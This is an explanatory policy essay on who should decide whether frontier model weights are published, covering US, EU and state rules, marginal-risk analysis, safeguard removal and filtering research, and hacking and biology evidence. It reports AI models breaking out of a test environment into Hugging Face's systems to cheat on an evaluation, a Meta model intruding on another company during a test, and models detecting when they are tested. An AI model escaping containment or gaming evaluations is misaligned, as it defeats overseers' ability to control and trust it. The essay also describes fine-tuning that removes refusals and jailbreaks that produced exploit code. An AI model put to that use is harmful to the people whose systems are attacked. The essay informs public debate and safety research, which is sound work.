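# Should developers alone decide whether to release frontier model weights?

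## What is being decided, and who decides it now?

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which is enough to run and modify the model. The developer can keep this file on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their strongest models. Or it can publish the file for anyone to download, as Nvidia does in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do in China. Models with published weights are called open-weight, and the rest are called closed. The developer cannot undo publication, because it cannot delete the copies other people have made.

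Since July 2025, the US government's stated policy has been that the developer decides whether to release a model's weights. Critics of that policy want outside testing before release, or a power to block release, once a model passes a set level of dangerous capability. In practice, the developer's freedom already varies with the country, the size of the company and the amount of computing power used to develop the model. In the United States, it also depends on whether the developer releases the weights, with closed models receiving more scrutiny than open ones.

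### What the weights give their holder

Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and get outputs back, so the developer can log exchanges, block them with a filter, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. The developer can't do any of this to someone who has a copy of the weights. According to an analysis of export controls in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, an adversary with the weights could run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, and study it to build a competitor.

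Ordinary users gain the same powers and can use them for more routine purposes. A hospital can run the model on records that must stay in the building. A researcher can examine the model's internal computation, which users of hosted services generally can't see. A start-up can fine-tune the model (train it further on its own examples) and sell the derivative model, and the original developer can't later take that product away. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are the training and filters a developer adds to stop a model from helping people cause harm.

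Model weights are less useful to people who lack the hardware to run them. Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters alone take up about 500 gigabytes of memory. Many users of such models therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can filter and log requests much as a closed developer can. But those users can switch to another host or run the model on their own machines.

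Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that release is a scale with six positions, from fully closed to fully open. A developer can keep a model to itself. It can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published successively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months while watching for misuse. It can let people use the model through a web page, or offer a programming interface that other firms can build on. It can publish the weights, or publish them along with the training data, code and documentation.

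The dispute centers on the step from interface to download because nobody can reverse it. The scale also shows what options a developer has short of that step. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sold Claude Fable 5 with heavy safeguards and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Arrangements like the one for Mythos are usually called structured access, meaning that chosen users get more than ordinary access while the developer keeps the weights.

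Fewer models are fully open than the word "open" suggests. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in a law review article, divide AI openness into compute, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions for every conversation). A company can be open about one of these and disclose nothing about the rest, and most disclose nothing about data. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, tested Meta's Llama 3.2 against the standard definition of open-source software and found that small changes to the licence would fix most of its failures. The serious failure was the missing training data, without which a user can adjust the weights Meta supplied but cannot retrain the model to produce new ones.

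Critics call it "openwashing" when developers label a model open source without making it so. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse surveyed more than 45 generative AI systems in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024) and concluded that many self-described open-source models were open-weight at best. This matters to the question of who should decide because developers cite outside scrutiny as one benefit of openness, and outsiders can do only part of that scrutiny with the weights but not the data. Whether a model counts as open source also has legal consequences in Europe.

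### American policy up to the Action Plan

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 instructed the Commerce Department to study open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president, published the resulting report in July 2024, about a week after Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which came close to the best closed models of the time. NTIA advised against restricting the publication of weights for the time being. It considered marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that the government instead collect evidence on capabilities and misuse, compare that evidence with thresholds, and act if a model crosses one, if necessary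 by limiting access to weights. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A week before that, the outgoing administration had issued its AI diffusion rule, an export control on advanced chips and, for the first time, on model weights. It created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule did not cover published weights, because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the moment. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, sensibly, since there is little point in guarding something weaker than what anyone can download. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects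 that the exclusion of published weights left most open development outside the export control system. The objection has some force, because a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single customer in any of many countries, but not to publish them for everyone.

Companies never had to comply with the weight controls. In May 2025, shortly before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

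America's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. In an often-cited sentence, it says that the decision "of whether and how to release an open or closed model" is "fundamentally up to the developer", but that the federal government "should create a supportive environment for open models". The support it proposes is modest: a better-functioning market in computing power for start-ups and academics, more private computing and models for researchers through the National AI Research Resource, a new federal research plan, and meetings to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The plan also has the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers, so it treats developer choice and government testing as compatible. But the plan is a policy statement without legal force, and developers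 remained free to decide mainly because no statute had ever restricted them.

### 2026: tests for closed models

The administration changed its approach because of models' hacking ability, and on June 2, 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold does not take into account biological risks or loss of control. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for the "development, publication, release,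 or distribution" of new models.

The order doesn't mention open weights, but its design assumes a closed model, because the 30 days lead up to a release to trusted partners. A developer that posts its weights online has no such stage.

Ten days later, the government imposed a mandatory requirement. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

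A report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards prompted Commerce to suspend access to the model. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same exercise on other models and found that all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, whose models anyone can download. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, Commerce suspended access to a hosted model over an ability that was already freely available.

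Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Under the terms in a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

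The government did not publish the directive's legal basis. Just Security thought it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never for anything this broad. A directive like this depends heavily on the developer hosting the models. Anthropic could turn them off, train a new filter against the reported technique and turn them on again. If it had published the weights, it could not have turned off the copies other people were running.

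### The August framework and its exemption

The June order required a voluntary testing framework, which the White House presented to staff from the leading companies on August 4. The administration had still not published the text on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Public information about the framework's scope comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

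*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the White House framework covers only closed, proprietary US models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity skills. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said that open-weight models fall outside it. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), nobody has clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During a review, the model sits in a high-security environment, and apparently even the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

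It is less clear whether the framework covers foreign open models. Ramkumar describes the exemption as one for American open models, which might suggest that Chinese ones are covered. But if the framework applies only to closed US models, it doesn't cover Chinese open models either. Nolan reads it that way, as does MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Some officials had floated separate restrictions on Chinese open models, including export controls, in retaliation for alleged distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

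Open-weight models could lose their exemption from review if their capabilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese wire story that relays the American reports. The reports give no figure for how large the jump would have to be, and because the benchmark is classified, open developers can't tell in advance when a model will reach the threshold.

The review is also not quite voluntary for the companies inside the scheme. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing it would be risky, especially if safety concerns surfaced afterwards, and after June they had reason to think so. MacCarthy calls the framework voluntary in name only. Open developers worry instead about being excluded. Some told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model at all, and that customers might switch to closed products with government endorsement. Stan (2026), in *A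 secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, urged the president in a coalition letter of September 9 to publish the framework's text.

The White House Accord of September 29 works differently because it applies to companies rather than models. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves". In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies have until December 31 to form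 internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

On a plain reading, these commitments apply to Nvidia's open releases as much as to its other work. It is not yet settled whether the January standards will treat the publication of weights separately. Either way, an auditor of internal controls can check only whether a company followed its own procedure, and the accord does not cover developers that never signed it, such as the American start-up Reflection AI or any Chinese company.

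### Europe and the states

European law has no such gap. The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025 and gives them four basic duties: keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to firms that build on the model, maintain a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that publishes its weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both documentation duties, but must still maintain the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

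The European Commission interpreted this exemption narrowly in its guidelines of July 2025. A provider loses it by charging for the model, restricting it to research, or requiring very large users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences have such a clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so a developer that uses the term "open source" loosely can lose the exemption in Europe.

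The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models, open or closed, must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

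Capable models can also come in under it. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per word-fragment of training text. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model of December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

or a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, including its capabilities and its number of users, but it has to take that step itself. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk AI systems and touched neither the open-source exemption nor the compute line.

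Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models and to order them to withdraw a model from the market. But providers don't need the Commission's permission to publish weights, and a withdrawal order does little about weights that people have already copied.

Three American states have also legislated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts publishing weights as deployment, because its definition covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. A developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train must therefore publish a transparency report when it releases the weights, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

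From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers above the same revenue threshold to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties requires developers to get a state's approval before publishing weights. Incident reporting is probably also a lighter burden for open developers, because they see little of what happens on other people's machines.

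### The position in December 2026

An American developer can publish model weights today without anyone's approval. Below the state and European thresholds, it has almost complete discretion. Above them, it must meet documentation, testing and reporting requirements, and in Europe it must also reduce the risks it finds, but it still decides whether to release. Bills in Congress would change this, but none has become law. By contrast, the developer of a leading closed model can release it only as long as the government does not object. This condition is informal, but the government has already objected once.

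This arrangement has several causes, but a finding that open release is safer is not one of them. The strongest models are closed, and Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open ones do not yet match them, so a threshold set at the state of the art applies to closed models first. Washington also wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones. The industry pressed that case hard, in a campaign that MacCarthy credits to Nvidia and the Little Tech Association and in an open letter on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026). The tool that Commerce adopted in June works on a company that still controls access. No one has tested whether Commerce could use it to stop a first publication, while the developer still holds the weights.

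Meta may present the first awkward case for the framework. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test that a contractor had misconfigured. MacCarthy reports that in August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. According to press accounts of the framework, the decision to publish would be enough to take the newer model outside federal review.

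## How much harm and how much protection does release add?

Exempting open models from review makes sense only if publishing weights adds little to what people can already do. NTIA applied that test in 2024. Anthropic used a version of the test in June 2026, when it argued that a downloadable Chinese model could write the same exploit that had led Commerce to restrict Fable 5. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard method for making this comparison, adapted from threat modelling in computer security.

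### Counting only what a release adds

The method has six steps, and Kapoor and colleagues try it out on software that searches for security flaws. The analyst first identifies the threat, meaning who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. In this case, the attacker could be anyone from a lone hacker to a state. The second step is to assess the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have for years used automated tools to hunt for flaws, and they need only one usable flaw. The third step is to assess existing defences, such as layered security and bounties for people who report bugs.

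In the fourth step, the analyst estimates how much risk open models add. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used one to automate the search for software flaws. The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders can respond. In this case, they could run the same models on their own code. Last, the analyst states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that the marginal risk was low assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improved models would not shift the balance sharply toward attackers.

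Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and there were already victims. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but they couldn't establish added risk on their own. The method itself doesn't weigh risks against benefits, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

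The risk a release adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose criminals break into ten water utilities a month with existing tools, and a new open model published on March 1 raises that to sixteen. A rival would have published an equally capable model on May 1 anyway, so the release adds six break-ins a month for two months, or twelve in all. Compared with a world that never gets such a model, it adds six a month for as long as the utilities stay vulnerable.

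Even the figure of twelve depends on what defenders would have done with the two months. Suppose the utilities had already seen the danger in a closed model and will have fixed the weakness by the end of June. A March release then exposes them for four months and a May release for two, so the earlier release again adds twelve break-ins. But if they start work only when the attacks begin, and need four months, they suffer twenty-four extra break-ins whether the release comes in March or May.

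Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose there are ten break-ins a month, and six developers publish models in turn over a year, each adding two break-ins a month compared with the best open model before it. A reviewer who objects only to increases of more than five a month would pass all six, and the rate would rise to twenty-two. If the reviewer had measured against the rate at the start of the year, the third release would have failed. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a series of releases could reach dangerous capability without any single large jump, so developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. However, if someone abroad publishes the third model anyway, a reviewer using the fixed baseline would still block a fourth of the same strength, which would protect nobody.

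A developer that wrongly withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't take back weights it has already released. For example, people can go on misusing old image models, however good the safeguards on future ones are. Released weights also become more useful as people build better tools around them, so a test on release day probably understates what the model will eventually do. But permanence helps researchers too, because closed developers regularly retire models, and nobody can then repeat experiments on them.

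### Do safeguards survive release?

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, further in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Because the safety training could be removed, the risk depended on the model's underlying capabilities.

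In biology, the altered model beat the expert baseline on written questions about the stages of creating a threat, but was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, then a leading closed model from OpenAI, on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, but lower than o3 on the other in-house tests. The two scored about the same on outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. The altered model generally scored higher than the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. The extra training barely improved its hacking ability, which remained below o3's, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

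In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) reports only Wallace and colleagues' conclusion that the release "could add new biorisk capabilities". But they also called the addition small and said it did not significantly advance the frontier. Their comparison may overstate the addition, because they didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training. It may also understate what attackers can do now, because Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and limited training data, and attackers have since had more than a year to do better.

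A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect on its biology scores. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more thoroughly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for the strictest version removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the main training text. The filtering did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities.

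Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, failed within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of threat-related text. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is not much in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. The research dataset they used and its test questions together cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, and no defence withstood every combination of attacks. The experiment also used small models and multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge.

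Newer work by the company AE Studio, with researchers at Anthropic, aims for the effect of filtering without training a separate model for each group of users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to a network and direct most of what it learns from, say, virology papers into one of them. The developer can then switch that module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. The team measures the skill that remains without the module as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would make it equally good at predicting text in the field, so a score of 1 means that removing the module had no effect.

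With complete labels on the training text, the modules did about as well as filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more thorough as the models grew. With only half the text labelled, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed fields, against 0.85 for filtering, which lets unlabelled material through. A developer could remove the risky modules before publishing weights, but Roland and colleagues only suggest this. Their simulated attacker had about half a million tokens to retrain with, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien's. They haven't tried the method at frontier scale or on a model further trained to be a usable assistant, and they measured text prediction, which doesn't directly measure the ability to do harm.

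These methods look more promising for biology than for hacking. Much of dangerous biology is specialised factual knowledge, and a developer can leave a good deal of it out of a model. Hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, and Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate wanted and unwanted abilities that overlap. Most of the hacking failures that Wallace and colleagues saw came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which developers are trying to fix anyway.

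Developers also have to install safeguards in the first place. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can accidentally weaken safeguards while fine-tuning for harmless purposes.

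### Hacking: the gap and what attackers could do with it

If safeguards fail, the main protection left is the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, published its first estimate of this gap for hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it used fewer tests. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

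Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Since Barry used a different measure and the result lies within AISI's range, it isn't good evidence that the gap has widened. Open models are closer in general ability, where Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

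These figures are the real-world equivalent of the two months in the invented example. A company that published the weights of today's best closed model would give the public that model's abilities perhaps three to seven months early, while a company whose model only matches the best open one would add much less. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. It also cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

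Capability scores don't account for the price of using a model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, scored similarly to Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore afford about forty attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, and those extra attempts make the attacker more dangerous even if the model is no better.

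Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, provides direct evidence of what open models can do. In a controlled test for Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that the model worked autonomously and that Firefox has more than 200 million users.

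A controlled test shows what attackers could do with an open model, but not how often they do it or how much risk the model adds. The added risk depends on what the same attackers could have done with other tools. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reopened the question after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, and took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

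Defenders have already used open models. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, closed OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, to cheat on a security evaluation. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards for the test. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, but that meant sending them real attack commands, and their guardrails could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own hardware. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline and traced which credentials the intruders had touched. Hugging Face said the analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent no sensitive data outside the company.

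The test of added effect also applies to benefits. Hugging Face might not have needed an open model if it had already been vetted for access to a closed one with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic's partners have been for Mythos 5. But it needed help immediately, and victims can't always arrange vetting in advance. GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it was months behind the frontier. The incident is therefore a strong argument for having capable open models available, but a weaker one for releasing the most capable model.

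### Biology: one trial and a long argument

The evidence on biology is thinner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, against about 7 percent of the internet group. These percentages represent only four or five people in each group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

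So mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But with so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and it didn't test newer models or people with some training. If open models trail closed ones by three to seven months, the best open models today are about as capable as closed models from mid-2026, a year newer than those in the trial. Zhang argues that evaluators should specify the attacker they have in mind before they test. This matters because attackers can differ as much as Hong's novices and the team with millions of dollars that OpenAI imagined.

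Biosecurity researchers disagree partly about what stops people from making biological weapons. Some think information was never the main obstacle. Much of it is already online, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding it. If the main obstacles are laboratory skill and materials, controls on those will do more good than controls on models. Others worry that models are learning to do practical troubleshooting that used to require an experienced colleague, and benchmark scores give some support to that worry.

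They also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A company can't add such safeguards to a model after publishing its weights. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A requirement to prove safety before release will therefore probably never be met, but waiting for proof of harm may mean acting too late.

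### What safety researchers need weights for

Researchers with the weights can examine and alter a model's internal computation, retrain the model, and test whether a safeguard holds. AISI says that some of its research on model transparency depends on this.

For example, O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics after training. The two looked about equally good when testers could only send prompts. After ordinary, harmless fine-tuning, the protection from circuit breaking quickly wore off, but the protection from filtering did not. Outsiders could not have discovered this difference using prompts alone.

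Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, studied why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with the bad behaviour. Suppressing that pattern also removed most of the bad behaviour in versions of the model trained on different data.

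The two experiments used models with 6.9 billion and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, so they don't show that safety research needs the strongest model's weights. Some problems may appear only in the strongest models. Structured access could let outsiders study those problems, but the developer would then choose who studied them. The filtering experiment also required the training data as well as the weights.

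### How the International AI Safety Report weighs it

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, for the second *International AI Safety Report*. They say open-weight models have significant benefits for research and business, especially for people with fewer resources. They also say that release is irreversible, safeguards are easy to remove, and misuse is hard to trace outside monitored services. According to Zhang, they also caution that estimates of marginal risk can mislead, because analysts need a shared baseline and often can't establish one.

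Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often detect when they are being tested. The report does not weigh the harms and protections to reach a verdict for or against release. It makes no policy recommendations and leaves governments to decide which error to risk.

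## Why leave the decision to developers?

Many of the companies that build, host and use open models think the developer should decide when evidence can't settle whether a release is safe. Their main joint statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published on July 24, 2026, while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models.

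The signatories acknowledge that open release carries "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, and ask the government to fund shared datasets and testing tools, widen access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions". The letter doesn't rule out testing a model before release, and the word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later. It is a better argument against a ban than for letting developers alone decide in every case.

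### Who signed, and what they sell

The first 25 signatories included the open-model developers Mistral and Reflection AI, Hugging Face, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By August 3, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX (which owns the Grok developer xAI) and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models for research. Anthropic did not sign. It published its own position three days after the letter, as Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development*.

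Most of these positions fit how each company makes money. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run models on, and Hugging Face needs a supply of open models to host. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in open developers such as Mistral, though also in OpenAI. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which cheap open ones undercut. EleutherAI has no such product to protect, but its researchers need weights to study.

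OpenAI and Google are surprising signatories, since they too earn their money mostly from closed models. But signing the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything, so they could keep their best models private and still oppose rules that might one day cover their smaller open ones.

### Competition and control

Any host can sell access to an open model, so hosts compete on price. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), published by Andreessen Horowitz, cites an estimate that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70 percent and saved customers $25 billion. Customers would get that saving only where the cheaper model worked as well for their task.

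The signatories also worry about concentrated power. If a few companies hold all the strong models, a breach or a bad decision at one of them affects everyone who depends on it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models and whose newsletter, Interconnects, is a signatory, similarly argues in *Kimi K3* that any one company will probably have trouble controlling such an important technology safely, so it is better to have more people involved. Still, publishing weights does more to spread the use of a model than the ability to make one. Training a frontier model costs so much that a handful of companies decide whether there will be another open one.

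A more immediate benefit is that users control their own systems. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, a customer running an open model on its own machines would have kept working. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, writes in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that a company can also keep using one version of an open model and run it without an internet connection.

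A company can get all this from a good open model, even if the strongest models stay closed for a while, so a short review of a few models a year would do it little harm. Ramaswamy and Perault answer that rules can amount to "bans in disguise". For example, nobody can revoke an open-source licence, so a law that requires developers to revoke licences makes open release impossible. They make a similar complaint about California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to guard against misuse and harmful modification of their models, and an open developer can do little about either once other people have the weights. These are good objections to badly drafted rules, but a test before release doesn't require the developer to control the model afterwards.

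### Many eyes, and punishing misuse

The signatories' safety argument comes from open-source software. Ramaswamy and Perault quote the maxim "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which they credit to Linux creator Linus Torvalds, though the programmer Eric Raymond coined it and named it after him. Outsiders with weights do find flaws they couldn't find with prompts alone. When someone finds a bug in Linux, its maintainers publish a fix, and users have good reason to install it. But if someone finds that an open model gives useful help with a pathogen, the developer can publish a safer version, and the people who want that help will keep the old one.

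The Open Source Initiative goes further, saying that research it cited to the White House found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which further training cut refusals to nearly zero.

A better argument is that open models help defenders, as when Hugging Face used one to investigate its own break-in. Kristian Stout, who writes for the International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank, argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, while open models running locally could detect phishing and review logs cheaply. Those jobs probably don't need the most capable model available, though.

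Advocates of open release propose punishing misuse instead of limiting release. Ramaswamy and Perault would hold the person who causes harm responsible and shield developers of open models from liability for what others do with them. Stout looks for the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, and concludes that this is usually the company that provides access to a model, because it can see accounts, payments and patterns of use.

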